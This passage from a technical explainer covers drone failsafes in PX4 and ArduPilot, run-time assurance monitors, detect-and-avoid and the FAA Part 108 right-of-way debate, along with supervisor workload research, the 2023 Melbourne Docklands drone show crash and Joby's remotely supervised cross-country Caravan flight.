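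Losing satellite positioning is harder to handle because most of the other responses depend on it. In an automatic mission, PX4 first tries to return, which requires a valid global position. Without one, it tries to land using a local estimate of its movement, for instance from a downward camera. If that is missing too, it simply descends. ArduPilot compares its sensors with each other. If the satellite position jumps but the accelerometers measure no acceleration, its confidence in the position falls. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the failsafe triggers when two of the three error scores, for compass, position and velocity, stay above a threshold for one second, and by default the drone then lands. In one logged incident, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite position, and the aircraft switched to landing soon afterwards.

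ArduPilot's default landing assumes that a remote pilot will steer against the wind during descent. Without one, a drone descending from 60 metres at 1 metre per second takes a minute to land, and a wind of 5 metres per second could carry it up to 300 metres. Lost positioning has also been suspected in a fatal accident in South Korea in 2012, when an S-100 drone crashed into its own control vehicle and killed one person. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean GPS interference was the cause.

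A false position is worse than a missing one because the drone keeps navigating by it. Newer PX4 versions can compare the positions from two receivers and react if they differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. This detects a faulty receiver, but probably not a fake signal strong enough to affect both.

PX4's low-battery warnings come at fixed percentages, which is too late for a drone far from base. At 7%, the drone in the earlier worked example could fly only about 1 km. PX4 therefore also has a version of the energy rule, which sends the drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get there. In version 1.16 this return is on by default. In the current documentation it works with only two of the battery settings, and under the others the drone just warns, so an operator should check this behaviour again after every software update. The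 return also needs an estimate of the remaining flight time. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default, the drone may have no estimate, and then it neither returns nor warns.

ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests two battery thresholds, with the drone returning at the higher one and landing at the lower. The lower one is especially useful with a supervisor on the ground, because if somebody cancels the return to let the drone finish a delivery, the higher threshold will not trigger again.

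A geofence is a boundary stored in the autopilot. PX4's standard geofence acts only once the drone has crossed it. PX4's development version adds an inner boundary, off by default, so that a drone can hold there and terminate its flight only if it crosses the outer one. The gap between the boundaries must exceed the drone's stopping distance, which can be over 100 metres for a fast delivery drone, even without allowing for a tailwind or position error.

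PX4 can detect a failed motor by comparing the current it draws with the current expected for its command. It can then redistribute the work among the remaining motors, return, land or terminate the flight, but an operator has to choose one of these responses because the default only warns. If the drone has a parachute, terminating the flight releases it, while just stopping the motors does not. By default, the check for excessive tilt waits one second before it reacts. A drone that loses all lift at 12 feet, the height from which Amazon releases parcels, would hit the ground before then, in about 0.9 seconds.

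A wrong sensor reading can also stop working motors. PX4 shuts motors down two seconds after it detects a landing, so a false detection in mid-air would make the aircraft fall. A similar error preceded the crashes of two Amazon drones at Pendleton, Oregon.

### When the preset response is the wrong one

A drone returning home can hit an obstacle. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*, the drone climbs to 60 metres by default, or stays at its current height if that is greater, then takes the shortest route home that respects the geofence, relying on height to clear obstacles. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* gives a default of only 15 metres, which is lower than many trees. Climbing is dangerous for a drone inspecting the underside of a bridge. The direct route home may also pass through a crane that the drone flew round on the way out. Operators can reduce this risk by making the drone retrace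 its outbound route, which both autopilots allow in some form, but the longer route needs more charge.

The failure that triggers a return can also make the return harder to complete. PX4 has a separate check for fixed-wing drones whose position estimate has become inaccurate but has not been lost. The check is off until the operator sets a threshold, and its default response is to return, so the drone flies home using the inaccurate estimate. PX4 also returns by default when a drone that takes off like a helicopter and then flies on wings loses the motor that pushes it forward. The drone switches to its lifting rotors, which give it much less range, so it may not reach a base it could easily have flown to on its wings a minute earlier.

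The basic land response brings the drone down wherever it is, which may be on a road or a playground. Some drones, including Amazon's, avoid this by using cameras to choose a landing spot, but they need working cameras and enough charge to search for one.

Two faults together cause trouble that neither causes alone. Suppose an operator sets the drone to return if it loses the stick signal and to land if it loses the ground station. A single broken antenna could cut both. The drone still has a position fix and plenty of charge, so flying home would be safe, but PX4 picks the more severe response and lands it, possibly on a motorway. The severity scale measures how much of the flight the drone gives up, not the danger to people underneath, and in this case the more severe response is more dangerous to them.

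The five faults in the table make ten pairs, few enough for an operator to write down the intended result of each. PX4 has a simulation for checking what the software does when failsafes coincide. The intended results should also depend on the stage of the flight. For example, ArduPilot has an option to ignore new failsafes once the drone is landing, so that a lost link at 2 metres does not send it back up to return height.

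### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Failsafes respond when a component breaks. They are less useful when everything works and the planner still chooses a bad path, perhaps because it is a neural network meeting a situation unlike its training. Engineers cannot test such a planner in every situation it might meet. They can, however, put a safety monitor between it and the motors. One cycle, which the software repeats many times a second, runs as follows:

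1. The complex controller proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor predicts where that movement would take the aircraft, using sensor data that separate software has already checked for consistency.
3. The monitor works out whether the aircraft could still recover before breaking a limit if the complex controller kept control for one more cycle.
4. If it could, a switch passes the proposed command on unchanged.
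5. If it could not, the switch hands control to a simple, thoroughly tested controller, which might only brake and hover.
6. When the aircraft is well inside its limits again, the switch may give control back.

Take a drone that must not cross a boundary. The monitor has to act while the distance to the boundary is still at least

v·t + v²/2a + margin

where v is the speed towards the boundary, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 3 metres per second squared and a 10-metre margin for position error, the monitor must trip at 87 metres. At 10 metres per second it can wait until 32 metres. The monitor needs to know nothing about how the planner works, only the aircraft's position, its speed and how hard it can brake.

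*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a variant for cases where no simple formula gives the recovery distance. The aircraft simulates an escape on board in every cycle, and the monitor checks that the escape is feasible and safe. If a cycle produces no valid escape, the aircraft flies the last one that passed. Because the checking guarantees safety, even a neural network can propose the escapes.

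Another variant adjusts the command gradually instead of switching controllers. It uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, and requires that h never shrink faster than a set fraction of itself per second:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

If h is the distance d to a boundary, the rule becomes v ≤ k·d, so the permitted speed falls as the drone gets closer. For a drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, k can be at most 0.15 per second. At that limit, the drone begins to slow 133 metres from the boundary, twice the distance that full braking requires, because its braking eases as it slows. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers the use of control barrier functions on a crewed jet, the VISTA F-16.

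The industry standard for safety monitors is ASTM's F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving in advance that every piece of software is correct (design-time assurance). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, several of whom helped write this second edition, explain the thinking behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, switch and recovery controller must meet the assurance level that the complex controller would otherwise have needed. Every condition in which the complex controller will operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery controller that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or ban flight in that condition.

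The recovery condition is the hardest for drones to meet. "Brake and hover" is a safe state for a quadcopter with a full battery, but not for a fixed-wing aircraft or a quadcopter without enough charge to hover. Meeting the conditions lets the operator update the complex planner after approval with little change to the approved parts. It also lets designers use commercial components that could not pass aviation certification on their own.

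One of the standard's worked examples comes from DLR, the German aerospace centre, which studied low-altitude cargo flights over thinly populated land. Its monitor checks the aircraft's position, not how the controller selects its actions. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system terminates the flight before it can reach a town. This is acceptable only because almost nobody lives below, so the design would be a poor choice for suburban parcel delivery.

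A monitor can be flight-tested before it is able to take over the aircraft by itself. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a project with Volocopter, a German air-taxi developer, that based its monitoring rules on aviation safety standards and the company's own requirements. In the final test flight, the monitor sent its findings to the remote pilot's ground station. The project left automatic responses triggered by the monitor for later development. The flight therefore supports the detection half of the design but provides little evidence about the handover to a recovery controller.

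Many test programmes leave that half to a person. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the safety pilot as the usual catch-all recovery function in tests of autonomous vehicles, and another of the standard's examples, an experimental aircraft with a learning controller, relies on such a pilot. Airbus also carried a safety pilot in its MQ-72C demonstrations. An operator that flies with no remote pilot does not have this backup, so a clean record from such tests does not carry over to its own flights.

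### The cost of a monitor that trips too easily

A wide margin can add risk, because every unnecessary trip of the monitor interrupts a flight and carries its own risk. Suppose the planner would cross a boundary on 1 flight in 100,000, and the monitor trips needlessly on 1 in 1,000. The monitor would then make 100 needless interventions for each useful one. At Amazon's rate of nearly 6,000 flights a day, that would mean about six needless interventions daily.

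Whether this is acceptable depends on the response. Holding for a few seconds only delays a parcel, but if the drone cuts its motors, the operator drops a hundred aircraft to prevent one crossing. With these figures, the response is worthwhile only if it does, on average, less than about a hundredth of the harm of the breach it prevents. This is a strong reason to use a mild response at an early threshold and terminate the flight only at a later one that hardly ever triggers by mistake.

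The same trade-off applies to ArduPilot's position check. Lowering its threshold to 0.6 makes the drone react sooner to a bad position estimate, but can trigger a landing during a sharp manoeuvre. Raising it towards 1.0 reduces false alarms, but a drone with a faulty compass will fly further off course before it lands. An operator that expects gusty weather has to tune the threshold in those conditions.

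A trip threshold can also make a place unreachable. If a customer's garden lies 60 metres from the boundary, a drone approaching it at 20 metres per second will trip the monitor 87 metres from the boundary. The planner must account for the monitor's limits and slow the drone early. PX4 does not check whether the margin of its inner geofence leaves any space. If it leaves none, the drone counts as in breach everywhere.

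If the monitor returns control as soon as the drone is back inside the limit, the planner may repeat its mistake, and control can switch between the two several times a second. The usual remedy is a gap between the two thresholds, for example taking over at 87 metres and handing back only beyond 120. False alarms also increase with the number of monitors. Ten independent monitors that each trip needlessly on 1 flight in 1,000 will together interrupt about 1 flight in 100. Monitors may also recommend different responses, and F3269 requires a clear order of priority among them but leaves the order to the designer.

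### Aircraft that broadcast their position and aircraft that do not

Detect-and-avoid systems have to handle aircraft that approach much faster than a drone can move out of the way. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying head-on towards it at 27 close at 87 metres per second. If the drone detects the helicopter 3 miles away, it has about 55 seconds before they meet, but if its camera only picks up the helicopter at 1 km, it has about 11.

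The easiest way for a drone to detect an aircraft at long range is to receive the aircraft's own broadcasts. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their satellite-derived position, height and speed at least once a second. A drone with an ADS-B In receiver can plot all of these aircraft, which are known as cooperative. Gliders, balloons, some crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to broadcast in much of the low airspace where drones fly, and the FAA can let police and military flights switch their transmitters off.

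PX4's *ADS-B/FLARM/UTM Receivers* describes a mode that draws two cylinders around each aircraft whose broadcasts the drone receives, a small one for a near collision and a larger one for uncomfortable closeness. The mode enlarges both according to the aircraft's speed, to give early warnings. The operator chooses whether the drone will warn, return, land, hold or terminate its flight at each of the four resulting conflict levels. None of these responses turns the drone away from the traffic, and a hold can leave it hovering in the other aircraft's path. PX4 handles only cooperative aircraft, and its developers caution that the mode does not by itself meet ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), which covers smaller drones that encounter crewed aircraft in lower-risk airspace.

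In *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared ways for drones to detect other aircraft. Cameras can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, but they confuse aircraft with birds and may work poorly in cloud. Microphones recognise the sound of an engine or propeller and work best in quiet, remote places. Ground radar works at night, but it has a short range and limits the operation to one area. Hills block ADS-B signals at low altitude, and GPS jamming can disable the system. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. Most relied on ADS-B In, so they depended on other aircraft broadcasting.

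A helicopter pilot's screen usually shows other aircraft but no drones, because the FAA generally bars drones from broadcasting on ADS-B. Officials fear that large numbers of drones would saturate the frequency.

### The dispute over who gives way

Under the current US rules for small drones, the drone yields to every other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to change this for drones flying under Part 108, its planned rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the proposal. The drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft

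- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- is over an area in the most densely populated of the FAA's proposed categories.

Drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crop duster without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone. The crop duster's pilot may be unable to see the drone, however, and the drone might have no means of detecting the crop duster, in which case the right-of-way rule would not prevent a collision.

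More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal touched on right of way. Many doubted that crewed aircraft could yield in practice, and others expected rules that vary by location to cause confusion. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots, argued in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Pilots' groups told the GAO that drones should carry ADS-B In plus a second sensor to avoid all other aircraft, and that gliders and ultralights may have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Some pilots worry that the authorities would use the broadcasts to enforce noise rules. A smaller group of commenters opposed making more crewed aircraft carry transmitters and suggested that drones should bear more of the burden of integration.

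Drone companies reply that ADS-B In is the most effective method available and gives them enough warning to move out of the way. One told the GAO that extra sensors would make a drone heavier and so more damaging if it hit an aircraft. Other commenters called the proposed detection requirements prohibitively expensive and unproven. Many supporters of wider broadcasting favour cheap portable transmitters for crewed aircraft, and some think compulsory broadcasting at low altitude is the only workable answer. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for crewed flights below 500 feet, but did not propose it because of the cost to pilots.

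The weight argument is reasonable for a 12-pound foam drone but much weaker for a 78-pound one, which would be dangerous to hit with or without a camera and can carry one more easily. The transmitter argument depends on the devices working. The US Department of Transportation tested portable ones in 2024 and found that their position in the cockpit, their orientation and the structure of the aircraft all weaken the signal, and that the losses can multiply. A pilot whose device failed without warning would believe they had right of way, but the drone would not detect them. When the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026, it asked whether devices should warn the pilot of a fault.

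The FAA had itself raised a similar objection to an advisory committee's 2022 recommendation that crewed aircraft without transmitters should yield to drones. It told the GAO that the recommendation overlooked low-flying aircraft that lack transmitters, and police or defence flights that have switched them off. Judging by the exceptions listed in its notice, the later proposal also appears to make such flights yield to drones outside the protected areas.

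The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities in place by about 2035. It believes this will need a new technology that lets drones and crewed aircraft communicate in both directions. The GAO's main finding was that the FAA had not defined responsibilities or technical milestones for this work. The GAO did not rule on who should give way, but it recommended that the FAA define both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress requires an integrated plan for the airspace by May 2027.

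Part 108 will arrive well before any such system. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. Until the FAA publishes it, operators need a waiver or exemption and must show how their drones will avoid other aircraft.

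## Supervising many aircraft without steering them

When the software handles blocked routes and common faults, the supervisor is left with the problems the software cannot solve or does not recognise. These problems are rare on any one aircraft, so operators give one person many aircraft to watch. How many one person can manage depends on what the supervisor can see, which commands work, and how often several aircraft need help at once.

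### What a supervisor sees and can order

A supervisor's screen usually combines a map of the fleet, a list of each aircraft's status and alerts, and a closer view of one aircraft. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) puts these elements into a mixed-reality headset for building inspections. The wearer sees a miniature 3D model of the site with the drones moving around it, a flat map and a written status list. A sound plays when a drone raises a warning, turns for home or lands. Only the selected drone sends its camera picture. Pilots who tried the system followed the work on the 3D model and used the written list mainly to answer alerts.

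The usual orders are few, and an aircraft can fail to carry out any of them.

| Order | What the aircraft does | Why it may refuse, delay or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | The wind is too strong for its motors, or it has too little charge to wait |
| Return | Flies back to base | It has no position fix, or too little charge for the distance |
| Land | Comes down where it is or at a nearby site | It is still looking for clear ground |
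| Reroute | Flies to new waypoints | The new route enters a no-fly zone or breaks the energy rule |
| Ground the fleet | Stays on the ground; if airborne, returns or lands | It has lost its link and is following its own failsafe |

Grounding the fleet combines two orders that an operator should keep separate. Stopping take-offs only delays deliveries, and a fast enough stop could have kept the second drone from hitting the crane in Tolleson. Recalling every aircraft already in the air can be dangerous. The display drones that flew over Melbourne's Docklands in 2023 had no sensors for avoiding each other. Recalling the whole swarm would probably have caused many collisions, according to *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), a report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator.

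### Orders that fail or arrive late

Some refusals are sensible, such as rejecting a route through a no-fly zone, but others are design errors that nobody notices until an emergency. On 2 April 2024 a test drone at White Waltham airfield in England climbed and veered left as soon as its remote pilot switched on automatic mode. The pilot ordered flight termination from the main controller, but the designers had made the software ignore that command from that controller in automatic mode. The backup controller worked, but the drone hit two parked aircraft on its way down. Dent reports in *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13*, a bulletin from the British safety-reporting programme CHIRP, that the crew had taken off without a geofence because they were counting on the termination command. The operator has since changed the software. Anyone setting up a fleet should test every order in every flight mode,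 from every controller, before the first flight.

A partly working link can be worse than a failed one. In August 2021 a US Air Force Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, had been flying for 14 hours when the workstation controlling it froze. The aircraft was preset to fly home after such a failure, but the remote pilot did not cut the link, and it arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed in North Dakota. Investigators found that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link, according to Marchbank in *The unseen hand*. A supervisor therefore needs a way to cut the link to an aircraft deliberately so that its failsafe can start.

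Orders also go out of date. A drone flying at 27 metres per second covers 270 metres in ten seconds, so an order to land on the field below could take effect over a road. Distance adds little delay, since a signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes only about a quarter of a second. Long delays occur when the supervisor is busy with another aircraft or the network stores messages until the drone reconnects. The software can give each order an expiry time, because a drone that reconnects after two minutes could otherwise stop in mid-air for a problem that has already passed. The supervisor can also order a landing at a named place instead of "here".

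### How many aircraft one person can watch

Researchers on human-robot interaction call the number of robots that one person can handle "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. The formula is

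fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each aircraft needs 30 seconds of attention in every ten minutes, the supervisor can leave it alone for the other 570 seconds, so the fan-out is 570/30 + 1 = 20. The "+ 1" is the aircraft the supervisor is attending to while the others fly alone.

Twenty aircraft that each need 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes take up all of the supervisor's time. If alerts arrive at random and interventions vary in length around that 30-second average, alerts queue even on a quiet day. The standard queueing model for one repairer and a fixed set of machines gives an average wait of about 93 seconds before the supervisor turns to an alert with twenty aircraft, and about 21 seconds with ten.

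Aircraft in the same place also tend to have problems together. If one gust or network outage causes all 20 to send alerts at once, the supervisor reaches the last one after nine and a half minutes and finishes with it after ten. The hypothetical drone described earlier had enough charge to hover for four minutes and still deliver its parcel. A supervisor with 20 such drones could deal with eight in that time, and the other 12 would have to give up their deliveries. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot arms, acknowledges the same problem. It estimates that one person supervising ten arms would be busy 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

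The basic formula also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to work out what is going on. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a summary of the research, lists three kinds of waiting. An aircraft waits while the supervisor understands and solves its problem, while the supervisor is busy with other aircraft, and while the supervisor has not yet responded to a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these waits to the model and compared the predictions in a simulation of several identical aircraft. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated system in which the person only handled exceptions. Cuts of that size would reduce the 20 in the example to about 7 and 13 respectively.

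Sending one order to many aircraft can shorten the wait. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military swarms, points out that sharing a command among several robots cuts the interaction time per robot and so raises the fan-out. If a single return order resolved all 20 alerts, the last aircraft would wait no longer than the first. This works only when all the aircraft have the same problem and can safely respond in the same way.

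### What happens when people try it

Recent experiments suggest that supervisors lose track of individual aircraft well before the number of aircraft reaches the basic formula's limit. Xu and colleagues tested six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, on simulated inspections of five city buildings. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions, in varying order. Three times per session, the simulation froze, the display disappeared and the pilot answered questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many would probably stop within the next minute. The pilots also rated their own workload.

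| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss of awareness came between 5 and 10 drones, and pilots lost track of the drones much more than of the job's progress. A supervisor can therefore know that the work is going well without knowing which aircraft is in trouble. With 5 drones, the pilots replanned routes to finish buildings sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and answered alerts. One licensed pilot considered 5 comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

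Output per drone fell with 15 drones, but this is weak evidence of overload. The 15 drones covered about 480 of the site's 532 points, so they were running out of points to cover. The study also had only six pilots, and positioning faults rose with the number of drones, as they would in a real fleet. The study did not compare the headset with an ordinary screen.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how sudden changes in the number of drones affect the people watching them. Their 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their mental effort. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones rose or fell by two between clips. It fell after increases of eight or more and improved after decreases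 of that size. Participants described large increases as surprising or stressful. After small decreases, reported effort stayed higher than the new number of drones alone would explain.

Hunt and colleagues did not intend the task to represent a real failure, which software would often report by itself. Their participants were members of the public, and watching dots for seven seconds is very different from working a shift in a control room. Still, the result is a reason not to give a supervisor a colleague's whole fleet at once when the colleague takes a lunch break.

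The form of the alert also matters. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards and received visual alerts, touch alerts or both. Touch alerts, with or without visual ones, improved overall situational awareness compared with visual alerts alone, without adding to workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, so they may have missed things without realizing it.

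The main results of these experiments are about awareness, accuracy and effort. An operator also needs to know, for each fleet size, how long a supervisor takes to answer an alert and how many alerts go unanswered. It will have to measure both in its own control room, preferably by injecting simulated faults during ordinary shifts.

### Losing the picture, and designing for it

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Supervisors lose it more easily than people flying an aircraft themselves, because the software leaves them little to do. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that people are poor at monitoring automation when workload is low, and that an emergency after hours of monotony can startle them. He questioned the comfortable chairs and dim lighting of remote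 pilot stations, which encourage sleepiness. He also worried about managers walking in and interrupting, which is much easier in a control room than on a flight deck.

Reliable software makes the problem worse. If the aircraft would have resolved 199 of the 200 alerts a supervisor answered, waiting a little before responding starts to look reasonable. With every uneventful shift, the supervisor relies more on the automation and has less recent practice at intervening when it fails.

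Ranking alerts by urgency helps, so that a failed motor appears above a low battery on a drone that is already flying home. One pilot in Xu and colleagues' trials wanted to hear only about errors too complex for the software. Others wanted to group the drones by building and control each group as a unit. Grouping alerts by cause may be even more useful. If a mobile network outage cuts the links to twenty drones, the pilot could get one message about the outage, which may need only one order, instead of twenty that look like separate problems.

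Safe default actions give the supervisor more time to handle queued alerts. In trials by Xu and colleagues, drones resolved route conflicts, returned home or held position while the pilot steered another drone. *Reverse to Advance* proposes a similar arrangement for robot arms, in which only the arm that needs help pauses, but did not test it with several robots. Because no aircraft can hold position indefinitely, the default needs a time limit and a second action, such as returning home, that does not require a human response.

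An operator can also pool its supervisors. Suppose five supervisors each watch 20 aircraft in a different city, and a storm triggers alerts from all 20 in one city. If that city's supervisor works alone, the last aircraft waits nine and a half minutes. If all five share the alerts, each takes four aircraft, and the last one waits 90 seconds. Each helper's fleet grows from 20 to 24, a small increase compared with those that lowered accuracy in Hunt and colleagues' experiments. Pooling does not help if a nationwide outage triggers alerts from all 100 aircraft at once, because each supervisor still has 20 to handle.

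Members of a shared team also need enough common knowledge to take over each other's aircraft. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study with 28 participants and eight real robots, concluded that strict specialisation may not be the best way to divide work among several people. Some overlap in responsibilities gave participants flexibility and seemed to increase their trust in each other.

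### The ratios that regulators accept

Regulators have published few figures on how many drones one pilot may supervise. In Australia, a person needs specific approval from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) to fly more than one drone at a time. The approval for the company that flew the Docklands show named the pilots who could do so and covered only drones of up to 750 grams from one manufacturer. The show had 500 drones and a flight crew of two, which the company's own manual required but CASA did not. So small a crew can fly 500 drones because each drone follows a stored path and the pilot normally gives orders to the whole swarm.

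In parcel delivery, Zipline's ratio of one pilot to 100 aircraft is the highest published figure. By the fan-out formula, a pilot who spends 30 seconds on each intervention would be fully occupied if each aircraft needed help once every 50 minutes, so the ratio is workable only if aircraft need help less often than that.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 sets no single ratio of drones to supervisors. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, a trade-press account of an industry meeting, reports that one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet in some cases, for instance if the system has passed a validation check or the operator employs a flight coordinator, a role with its own legal duties. Under more restrictive permits, one person could supervise only one drone, even if it flies itself. Industry experts at the meeting called this limit arbitrary because utilities and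 public-safety agencies already supervise hundreds of drones centrally under waivers. Safe operation under waivers gives the objection some support, but it mostly reflects ordinary days. A regulator setting a ratio also needs to know how the team copes when many aircraft raise alerts at once.

### The Docklands drone show

On 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 small drones from a wharf in Melbourne for a light show over the harbour. Ten minutes later, 427 were in the water. Divers recovered 236 of those.

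The manufacturer's wind limit for the drones was 8 metres per second. The company's wind plan set the limit at 7.9 metres per second, measured five minutes before the flight, and an earlier version had set it at 7.2. The crew measured 7 metres per second on the ground 13 minutes before launch and took no further readings. There had been a gust of about 15 metres per second earlier, and the aviation forecast for an airport 11 km away gave gusts of about 14 metres per second and severe turbulence. Before launch, the pilot in command remarked that nobody had tested the wind at the height of the show. The plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to test it, but the pilots did not know this and their checklists did not mention it.

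During flight, the control software calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed and displayed it in the top right corner of the screen. Neither pilot knew that the display existed. It had come with a software update for which the company gave no formal training, and no alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The displayed wind speed reached 8 metres per second within seconds of launch and later reached 18.5.

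| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| About 18:30:40 | The screen lists 45 drones with errors; 78 more follow over the next 30 seconds |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving automatically towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders a hold but has not selected any drones, so it fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold order reaches every drone still connected |
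| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The screen loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilot did not try to stop the show until more than a minute after the first errors. The colours on the screen probably contributed to the delay. Red meant that the pilot had to act immediately, orange that the drone was returning by itself, and blue that the pilot only had to monitor. A drone out of position was marked blue, and at the worst moment 397 drones reported this error at once. One drone slightly out of place matters little, but hundreds meant that the wind was too strong for the swarm. The software ranked errors separately for each drone, so the pilot had to recognise the common cause.

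The hold order was wrong by the time it arrived, because the drones could not hold their position against the wind and stay in the air. Most of them sank into the harbour while the screen still showed them in hold mode. A supervisor's display should therefore show whether an aircraft is carrying out an order as well as whether it has received it. Until 18:31:11 the swarm was still above the wharf, where landing might have saved many of the drones, although some would probably have collided on the way down.

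The ATSB also examined why the crew launched. The harbour authority had given them a 15-minute window and refused to move it. The client wanted the show, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to see it. The copilot, who was the company's chief remote pilot and therefore senior to the pilot in command, said several times that conditions were suitable. The copilot was also out of practice, so the pilot in command did some of the copilot's tasks. Moving the show to avoid a boat's mast took up 18 of the last 30 minutes. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind, and the pilot in command had flown more than 30 shows without incident.

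The pilot also left an estimated 47 to 54 metres between the show's boundary and a public jetty, although the company's rules required 70 metres from the public. The ATSB calculated that more than 100 metres would have been necessary in the wind the drones met. Investigators treated the short distance as an added risk, not as a cause of the losses.

The company now sends up single drones to measure the wind, has two CASA-approved pilots at every show, keeps outsiders away from the crew before launch and requires the crew to decide at several points in the launch sequence whether to continue. These decision points are the most important of the changes for other operators. In the 2023 show, the next stage began automatically unless somebody intervened, so the show continued if the pilot was slow to understand the screen. The ATSB also recommended an alarm for excessive wind. The manufacturer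 replied that this was technically possible but did not commit to adding it.

### Joby's flight across the United States

Joby Aviation's flight across the United States in September 2026 had the opposite arrangement, with two pilots for one aircraft. The company, better known for its electric air taxi, had fitted a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo and passenger plane, with software that taxis, takes off, flies and lands. The plane left Concord, California, on 7 September and reached the North Carolina coast on 14 September, according to Popular Science. It covered 3,199 miles (5,148 km) in stages and diverted around thunderstorms. Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* that a safety pilot sat in the cockpit throughout and made no control inputs.

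The pilot in command was on the ground. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes the pilot's job as supervising the flight, updating the flight plan and talking to air traffic control. The pilot was at times as far as 3,738 km away, according to Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*. Because it had a remote pilot in command, the flight was not autonomous in the European legal sense.

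The system had already flown under long-distance supervision in 2025, when a Caravan equipped with it flew daily between Hawaiian islands with supervision from Guam, also with a safety pilot on board and without manual inputs, according to AFRL's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*. The 2026 tour mainly added more varied conditions. The software had to deal with busy airspace around Phoenix, bad weather and, according to Joby, some airports that were new to it.

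The flight is good evidence that the software can complete routine flights between ordinary airports without a pilot touching the controls. It is much weaker evidence for remote supervision because a safety pilot was on board, as in Airbus's MQ-72C tests. Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours with the system, but those totals do not separate out any flights with an empty cockpit.

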